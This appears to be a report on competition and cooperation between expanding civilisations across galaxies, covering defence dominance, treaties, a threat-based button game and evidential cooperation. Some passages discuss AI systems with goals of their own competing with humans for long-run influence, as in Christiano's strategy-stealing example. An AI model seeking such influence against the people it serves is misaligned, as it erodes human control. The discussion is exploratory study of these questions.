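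The Eudaimonians always have a use for another galaxy, because they can fill it with more happy people. A satiable civilisation has no such reason to keep up with the Locusts. Suppose ten civilisations expand equally fast into 100 galaxies, and five of them need only two galaxies each. Together, those five stop at ten galaxies, or 10% of the territory, and the others divide the remaining 90. If there were 1,000 galaxies, the same five would hold 1%, although each would still have everything it wanted (own calculation).

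Only a satiable civilisation that wanted a surplus for defence would keep expanding.

An incoherent civilisation may want more territory but fail to carry out a plan that takes billions of years. If it tends to reverse its decisions, it may set out intending to expand before it consumes, but then start consuming at the first comfortable star. Suppose each colony has a one-in-a-thousand chance of abandoning expansion too early. After 2,000 hops, about the number needed to cross a galaxy in short hops, only 14% of the lines of colonies would still be following the plan (own calculation).

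Shulman argued that computers can prevent values from changing by comparing spare copies of their instructions and correcting errors, which makes mutations far rarer than in living things. This would help a civilisation keep a consistent goal if it started with one, but it would preserve circular preferences just as faithfully.

Burners that use up resources without gaining speed fall behind. The burners left at the front would therefore be those whose burning happens to drive ships, and from a distance they would look just like locusts.

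### Copying a rival's strategy

The Eudaimonians keep their share by doing what the Locusts do. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines whether this works in general. The assumption is that whatever strategy one party uses to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, another party of similar size can gain about as much with a matching strategy. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it.

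His example is a world in which AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of resources and humans control the rest. Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans formed 99 groups, each as effective as the AI systems, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans would keep 99%. Taylor's argument was about unit-sum games, where nothing can be wasted. In a contest, copying an opponent's strategy can preserve a player's share while both sides waste a large part of the prize.

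Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. Several apply to the civilisations discussed here.

One is that people care about things other than long-run influence. He says that if the AI systems put all their resources into gaining influence and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems might end up with about 10% of the influence (the exact figure is 9.2%). He expects this to be a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers. A satiable civilisation can lose much more, because it stops competing once it has enough.

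Threats are another way to gain resources. If 1% of agents can destroy everything, they may demand half of it, and the other 99% cannot copy that strategy. A satiable civilisation would be an easy victim because, if it held 99 galaxies and needed only ten, it could hand over 49 without losing anything it valued.

Christiano also considers agents that do not mind if the world is destroyed, and so can take risks that others can't. A burner might behave this way without choosing to. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because he thinks deliberate attempts to kill everyone are a greater danger than accidents.

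A final objection, which Christiano credits to Wei Dai, is that some agents are better than others at acting together. It applies to any civilisation whose factions cannot agree on a lasting plan, even if each faction is perfectly rational. Christiano thinks humans could get around much of the problem, for example by holding a lottery for control of their pooled resources.

The assumption is also hard to apply to locusts, because a civilisation that copied a locust exactly would burn everything it won. A civilisation that wants to use what it wins can therefore copy a locust only up to a point.

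### Would competition have to be limited?

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that this last problem is harder than ordinary waste. Ordinary rivals would both gain from an enforceable agreement to slow down, but no such agreement would appeal to locusts, which like burning resources and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like agents from arising or becoming powerful. That could mean banning their creation, or limiting colonisation, population growth and military build-up. He finds this frightening, because whoever enforced such limits might become a tyrant or stop a civilisation from learning and changing.

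Carlsmith is also unsure that a civilisation could prevent selection for locust-like values. It might have to watch for such selection at every level, from individual minds to whole institutions. Agents that start to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that seek it only as a means, so the pressure towards locust-like values would never quite go away. Limits at home would not restrain aliens either. Carlsmith accepts that his civilisation could lose to fully locust-like aliens, though he guesses that none are close enough to matter.

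He does not assume that a universe of locusts would be worthless. They would need great intelligence to build ships and solve new problems, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. But he thinks a very bad outcome from unrestrained competition is plausible enough that nobody should simply let the competition happen.

### Does competition favour only locusts?

Beren Millidge offered a more hopeful view in a December 2025 talk about a future with many competing AI systems. Millidge noted that plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight in a largely uniform ocean, yet no single type has replaced all the others. Energy spent on one ability cannot be spent on another, so species specialise. Species also gain by evolving to counter any type that becomes common, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

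He argues that competition can produce kindness and fairness too, because groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who fight each other. This requires agents to have roughly equal power, something to gain by working together, good communication, and repeated dealings in which they remember one another's behaviour. They must also find it too hard to calculate the best moment for every betrayal, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

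Neighbouring colonies could meet these conditions, but distant civilisations would exchange too few messages. The comparison with plankton also weakens with distance, because a successful type of coloniser might already own most of the territory by the time distant rivals had seen it and worked out how to counter it.

Commenters on the talk objected that cooperating out of self-interest is different from friendship, since a selfish agent will stop as soon as cooperation no longer benefits it. Others doubted that cooperation among AI systems would include humans. Millidge agreed that competition does not always produce goodness, but maintained that it can, and gave human evolution as an example.

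His talk also suggests a limit on how far a coherent civilisation would spread. A colony billions of light years away would have to think for itself, and its values might drift. If the founders expected this, they might not send a probe that far. That would leave the farthest territory to civilisations that don't care what their descendants value.

The founders' choice depends on what would happen to the galaxy if they didn't launch a probe. Suppose a colony has a 10% chance of keeping their values. Launching takes so few resources that it still makes sense if a colony whose values drift is harmless, but not if such a colony does them more than a ninth as much harm as a loyal one does good (own calculation). If locusts would take the galaxy anyway, however, a colony with unfamiliar values may be no worse a neighbour than the locusts, and the founders have reason to launch.

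### How much defence dominance protects

Replying to Carlsmith, Greenblatt questioned whether locusts would burn much even if nobody restrained them. He thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that space is defence-dominant in most respects, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them. On his view, leaving locusts completely unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the value on average. He agreed that precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be weak, or while its strength remained uncertain.

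Greenblatt's 20% figure leaves out what locusts claim before anyone else arrives. Suppose locusts take everything if defence is weak, but only a share equal to their proportion of civilisations if it is strong. The expected loss is then 20.8% if 1% of civilisations are locusts, and 60% if half are (own calculation). The 20% figure is therefore roughly right only if locusts are rare at the start.

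The main argument for strong defence is that attackers must bring their forces a long way. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says the defender's advantage varies with scale. Everything in Earth orbit is within easy reach of missiles, lasers and debris, so war there would be very dangerous. Settlements spread farther apart are harder to hit, but better ships could make whole solar systems vulnerable again. He thinks defence has a great advantage at the largest scales, because cosmic expansion eventually separates the two sides completely.

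Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, reached a similar conclusion in his essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, finds his conclusion probably right but several of his steps wrong. For instance, a galaxy-wide array of weapons could not fire in sync during a battle, because the signals to coordinate it would take too long.

The critique also considers a projectile approaching a 100-kilometre target at 90% of light speed from one light hour away. The projectile takes about 4,000 seconds to arrive, so a sideways push of just 25 metres per second at the start would make it miss by 100 kilometres. But light from that point reaches the target only 400 seconds before the projectile does (own calculation), so the defender would need equipment stationed far out to push it in time.

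Defence could also fail because the largest and most efficient structures might be too slow to dodge attacks. Greenblatt also thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could cause vacuum decay, which he leaves out of his definition of defence dominance because nobody gains resources from it. He thinks vacuum decay and locusts could destroy comparable amounts of value.

He gives the same weight to a race to launch probes, which would put anyone who stopped to think first at a disadvantage. How much territory they would lose again depends on the distance between the groups. If two groups start ten light years apart with ships close to light speed, one that waits five years gets a quarter of the territory instead of half. If they start a billion light years apart, the same delay makes almost no difference (own calculation).

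### What a satiable civilisation keeps

Defence dominance lets a satiable civilisation keep what it has, but doesn't increase its share of the rest. In the example with 100 galaxies, the five satiable civilisations keep two galaxies each, and the five insatiable ones keep 18 each. Strong defence makes that division permanent, so if the satiable civilisations later discovered that they needed more, everything would already be taken.

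How much a civilisation must spend on defence depends on who might attack it. Suppose an attacker must spend nine times as much as the defender to win. A rational attacker would not spend more than it could gain, so a civilisation with two galaxies could deter it by spending 0.2 of a galaxy on defence. An attacker with 18 galaxies that didn't care about its losses could spend them all, and the defender would have to spend both of its galaxies to match that. If the same attacker had to spend 99 times as much as the defender, the defender would need to spend only 0.18 of a galaxy (own calculation).

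Satiable civilisations stop expanding early, which leaves more territory for such an attacker to grow into. If the region had 1,000 galaxies instead of 100, each insatiable civilisation would end up with 198. Even with a defence advantage of 99 to 1, a satiable civilisation would then have to spend both of its galaxies to hold off one rival willing to spend everything (own calculation). To keep two galaxies for itself, it would have to claim at least four before the unclaimed territory ran out.

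## Can civilisations agree not to burn the commons?

A satiable civilisation would not need spare galaxies for defence if it could rely on its neighbours' promise not to attack. Insatiable rivals could also save resources by agreeing not to race. Such an agreement can last only if both sides do better under it than by fighting, and each can see whether the other is keeping its word. Each must also be able to punish cheating, unless the other has made itself unable to cheat. Colonies around neighbouring stars might meet these conditions, but civilisations a billion light years apart would probably learn of a broken promise too late to respond.

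### What a cheat can gain

In Wei Dai's galaxy contest, two rivals end up with 0.75 galaxies each if they fight and 1 each if neither spends anything. An agreement is therefore worth a quarter of a galaxy to each. But if one side keeps the agreement, the other can take almost all of the second galaxy by spending next to nothing. The cheat then has almost 1.5 galaxies and its victim has 0.5.

The victim might notice in time to save some of the galaxy. Suppose the cheat takes part of it unopposed and without losses, and the two then fight over the rest in the usual way. The cheat gains only if it can take more than a third of the galaxy before the fight starts. At exactly a third, it ends up with the same 1 galaxy it would have had by keeping its word (own calculation).

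How much a cheat can take unopposed depends on distance. Colonies ten light years apart see each other's launches after ten years, which is too little time to take a third of a galaxy. If two civilisations are a billion light years apart and ships travel at 99% of light speed, a cheat's fleet reaches the halfway point after 505 million years, and the victim does not see the launch for another 495 million years (own calculation, ignoring cosmic expansion).

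Even reaching an agreement could take too long, since fast ships would arrive before the reply to a proposal did. To detect cheating sooner, each side could station automatic guards at the halfway point, where they would see a launch about 5 million years before the fleet arrived. But from a distance, sending the guards would look much like starting the race.

### Deals across a billion light years

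In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg expects civilisations to avoid some wars even without a treaty. He cites the defender's advantage, the threat to destroy disputed resources, and the shape of borders. Where two expanding civilisations with similar technology meet, their border is nearly flat, so neither can surround the other.

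According to the talk, mutually assured destruction, in which each side deters the other by threatening to destroy it in return, does not work at large enough scales. One likely reason is that retaliation would arrive hundreds of millions of years late, at an enemy spread over many galaxies. However, a defender can destroy its own resources at once.

One side could also offer the other something in return for restraint. In the talk, Sandberg says he thinks trade in raw materials is unlikely, because shipping them so far would use up their value. Accelerating cargo to 99% of light speed takes about six times the energy contained in its mass. He expects civilisations to trade information or services instead. They could also offer territory without shipping anything, by leaving some galaxies for the other side to settle.

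The two sides of such a deal cannot act at the same moment, so one has to deliver first and trust the other. Each side also has to commit all of its own colonies. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sandberg pointed out that if one end of an intergalactic civilisation made a deal with aliens, the other end might not hear of it for a billion years and could have made a different deal by then. He thinks a civilisation probably has to settle its standards for such matters before it spreads out.

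A civilisation could send copies of its decision-makers with every fleet, so that each colony could work out what the others would decide without waiting for a message. The method fails once the copies start to differ. Freezing their values would prevent that, but the civilisation could then no longer change its mind about anything important. Without frozen values, the colonies would have to stay close enough to compare their views from time to time.

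The other party to a deal may also disappear. Sandberg says in the interview that civilisations seem to have something like a half-life, with a risk of collapse that does not rise as they age. If two civilisations each had a half-life of a billion years and collapsed independently, the chance that both would survive a two-billion-year exchange would be one in 16 (own calculation). He suggests keeping backup civilisations that could resettle the space of any that collapsed.

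### The button game

Greenblatt expects that two civilisations that can overcome all these difficulties will find it fairly easy to agree not to burn resources, because he thinks few will have values like those of locusts. Wei Dai answered that an easy negotiation can still be lopsided, as in a game he invented earlier in the discussion to show why copying a rival's strategy can fail.

At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a loss for both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0.

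1. A moves first. It can surrender, which gives B the victory, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. It can also pass.
2. If A passes, B has the same three options, and its button gives B the 60% chance.
3. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning, and somebody certainly wins.

We can solve the game by starting with B's move. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press if it gets the chance.

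A can foresee this, so it surrenders and gets 2 for certain. If it passed, B would press, and A could expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A pressed, it could expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

Nobody presses the button and nothing is lost, but B wins everything because A cares more about avoiding the loss. The table shows what happens if different players care about the other's victory. The calculations are this report's own, except for Wei Dai's version.

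| Who values the other's victory at 2 | What happens | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning | Chance that both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A presses | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| Only A (Wei Dai's version) | A surrenders | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Only B | A presses | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| Both | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If both players care, they avoid the risk and have equal chances of winning. If only A cares, it prevents the loss, but its chance of winning falls from 60% to zero. If only B cares, its concern makes no difference, because A has already pressed the button.

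In Wei Dai's version, A would prefer an agreement that both will pass, which would give it an even chance of 3 or 2, worth 2.5 on average. But B would break the agreement, because it gets more from pressing than from passing.

A could threaten to press its button unless B first gave up its own for good. B would have reason to agree, since it gets nothing if A presses. But B has little reason to believe the threat, because A would rather surrender than carry it out. A therefore needs a way to bind itself, such as a machine that will press the button automatically. If B binds itself first, though, A is no better off than before. The civilisation that cares less about waste can make a believable threat without such a machine.

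The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press. If B's button worked less than half the time, B would pass, and so would A (own calculation). The game shows how a threat to burn resources can work, but not how often civilisations could make one.

### Who can make a deal?

A satiable civilisation that feels secure needs few extra resources to be satisfied. Suppose A has half a galaxy in Wei Dai's contest, needs 0.6 of a galaxy, and faces an insatiable rival B. If they compete, A ends up with 0.6 galaxies and B with 1.29. If B instead leaves A a tenth of the second galaxy, A still gets 0.6, but B gets 1.4. If A needs 0.7, B gets 1.3 from the same kind of deal, compared with 1.02 from competing (own calculation).

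These deals can also survive long delays, because B can let A settle its part first. Once A has enough, it would gain nothing by breaking its promise.

Two satiable civilisations that fear each other may have no reason to sign a treaty, even if they are wasting enormous amounts. In the earlier example, each spends its surplus of 0.4 galaxies on weapons and still faces a 10% risk of losing everything. If both agreed to spend the same tiny amount, they would save 0.8 galaxies between them, but the risk would still be 10%, and neither has any use for what it would save. A treaty would have to reduce the risk to interest them.

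A civilisation can also deter attack by threatening to burn its surplus. If it has ten galaxies and needs only two, it loses nothing by burning the other eight. Suppose an attacker could conquer all ten by using up resources equivalent to three, for a gain of seven. If the defender is certain to burn its surplus when attacked, the attacker gets only two galaxies and loses one overall (own calculation). An insatiable defender could make the same threat, but if it had any chance of winning the war, it would be burning galaxies it still hoped to use.

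The same civilisation could threaten in peacetime to burn its surplus unless a neighbour who hoped to buy it made concessions. The threat makes sense only if the civilisation wants something besides its two galaxies, such as protection or a say in how its neighbours treat their citizens.

One defence against threats is a reputation for never giving in to them. A civilisation with many colonies has a particular reason to refuse, because a colony that gave in would invite threats against all the others.

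None of this works on a burner. Other incoherent civilisations may respond to offers but then fail to keep their promises. One with circular preferences might agree to a division of galaxies and then keep asking to swap. One that tends to reverse its plans might sincerely promise to wait a billion years and later break the promise. It could still be a reliable partner if it fulfilled its side of the bargain at once, or built machines to keep the promise and gave up the power to stop them.

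A treaty can greatly reduce burning even if one civilisation refuses to join. Suppose ten civilisations start with a tenth of a galaxy each and compete for another galaxy, and one of them burns everything it has. If the other nine compete separately, the ten together burn 0.90 galaxies, and each of the nine ends up with 0.11. If the nine agree to act as a single player and share the results, the total burned falls to 0.32, and each ends up with 0.15 (own calculation). The nine would still have to stop one another from cheating.

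### Agreement without contact

Some philosophers and AI researchers think civilisations could cooperate without ever exchanging a message. A thought experiment called the Babyeater's dilemma illustrates what they might gain. It is named after fictional aliens who consider it right to eat their own children.

Suppose there are ten civilisations with different values, each on a world that the others can never reach. Each has a plan for its own world that is perfect by its own standards, and it cares equally about what happens on all ten worlds. It gives a score of 10 to any world that follows its plan and 1 to any world that follows another civilisation's plan. There is also a compromise plan, which all ten score at 3.

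If all ten civilisations follow their own plans, each scores its own world at 10 and the other nine at 1 each, for a total of 19. If all ten choose the compromise, each scores every world at 3, for a total of 30. But whatever the others do, a civilisation adds 7 to its own total by switching its world from the compromise to its own plan. It gets 37 if it is the only one to follow its own plan, and 12 if it is the only one to compromise (own calculation).

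The compromise doesn't have to be very good. With ten value systems, any plan that everyone scored above 1.9 would beat universal selfishness, although with only two, the score would have to be above 5.5 (own calculation). But there may be no such plan. If one civilisation wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as few as possible, any plan that is better for one is worse for the other. The example also assumes that civilisations care about places they will never see, since one that cared only about its own world would take the 10.

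Since the civilisations can't influence one another, something else has to link their choices. The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. If you cooperate, so will your copy, because it reasons as you do. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because it evaluates a choice only by its effects, whereas evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because it also takes into account what the choice reveals about the rest of the world.

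Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2017, extends this reasoning to agents who are similar but not identical. The universe may be large enough to contain many of them. The *Report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* explains that an agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents with different values are likely to cooperate too, so that all of them gain as if they had traded. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden relies on the principle that we should benefit the values of those whose decisions might correlate with ours, even if they cannot benefit us directly. For example, A might help B, B might help C, and C might help A.

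### Whose choices are linked?

The case for ECL depends on how strongly a civilisation's choices are linked to those of civilisations with different values. Suppose the ten value systems are spread evenly over a very large number of worlds. If one civilisation compromises, some worlds that share its values will probably do the same, and each of them lowers the first civilisation's payoff by 7. Each world with different values that also compromises raises that payoff by 2, and there are nine times as many worlds with different values as with the same values.

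Compromising is therefore worthwhile only if the link to civilisations with other values is more than 7/18 (39%) as strong as the link to those with the same values. This threshold would be the same if both links were a thousand times weaker (own calculation).

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the decisions of agents with different values are correlated strongly enough to justify compromise. In the model of decision-making he sketches, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values, though nobody has a way to measure either correlation. If he is right, a civilisation that compromised would mainly learn that civilisations elsewhere with the same values had also given up their best plans. He thinks this is a reason for humans and early AI systems not to base decisions on ECL, and probably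 for much more advanced ones too.

Linked choices could also reduce waste between neighbours. Suppose each player in Wei Dai's contest thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival reasons the same way and so will spend exactly what it does, whatever amount it chooses. Each would then spend 0.125 galaxies instead of 0.25, because half the time the rival would match any extra spending and leave it with no advantage (own calculation). But this requires both players to treat their own choices as evidence of what the other will do, so it would not work with a burner.

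Satiable civilisations differ in how much they can gain from this kind of cooperation. One that wants two galaxies in total, and already has them, gains nothing from help elsewhere, but one that wants two galaxies devoted to its values in every region of the universe has much more to gain. It could use the surplus in its own region to benefit others, hoping that similar civilisations elsewhere are doing the same for it.

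### A cosmic host

Bostrom's draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) is mainly about what kind of superintelligent AI humans should build, but it also suggests that cooperation on the largest scale may already exist. Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos. These could be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, beings who run our world as a simulation, or gods.

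Bostrom leaves open whether the members of the host are in open conflict, ignore one another, or act as one. He sees several ways they could have come to agree on rules, if they do agree. Their values might have converged as they matured, neighbours might have developed norms through contact, and members too far apart to meet might have predicted one another's choices and adjusted their own to match.

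He adds that two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Players in the galaxy contest are in the same position, since both would gain from an enforced peace. The host might even influence regions it cannot reach. If a distant civilisation cares about something the host controls, the host can treat that thing well or badly depending on how it predicts the civilisation will behave.

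Bostrom thinks the host would probably care less about what a new AI wanted than about how cooperative it was. He says its cooperativeness might depend partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily limited resources could satisfy its goals. He considers human values quite satiable in this sense, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. But this preference shows only that people are risk-averse, and they might still join a race if they knew what they would gain.

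A 2026 critique questions whether members of the host would be rational at all. Bostrom never says outright that they are, but they could hardly predict and adjust to one another's choices otherwise. The critique notes that animals and even slime moulds do well with simple habits that suit their surroundings. Alien civilisations might do the same, without reasoning about choices as human decision theorists do. Human language and technology may also be accidents of our evolution, so they may be a poor guide to how other minds work. The critique was written by someone who claims no expertise in evolutionary biology or philosophy.

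The objection is weaker against ordinary bargaining than against cooperation without contact. A civilisation that can carry out plans over millions of years, as sending ships between galaxies requires, can probably also keep a simple promise to a neighbour. But it could build excellent ships without treating its own choices as evidence about strangers it will never meet. If most civilisations don't reason this way, ECL would involve only the few that do.

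The critique also distinguishes norms, which last because each party expects the others to comply, from rules that a much stronger party imposes at almost no loss to itself. An imposed rule could prevent burning just as well, though the weaker parties might get very little of the resources it saved.

Even rational civilisations would find some rules hard to check. An outsider can see where a neighbour's territory ends more easily than what happens deep inside it, so civilisations might agree on borders long before they agree on how much each may burn within them.
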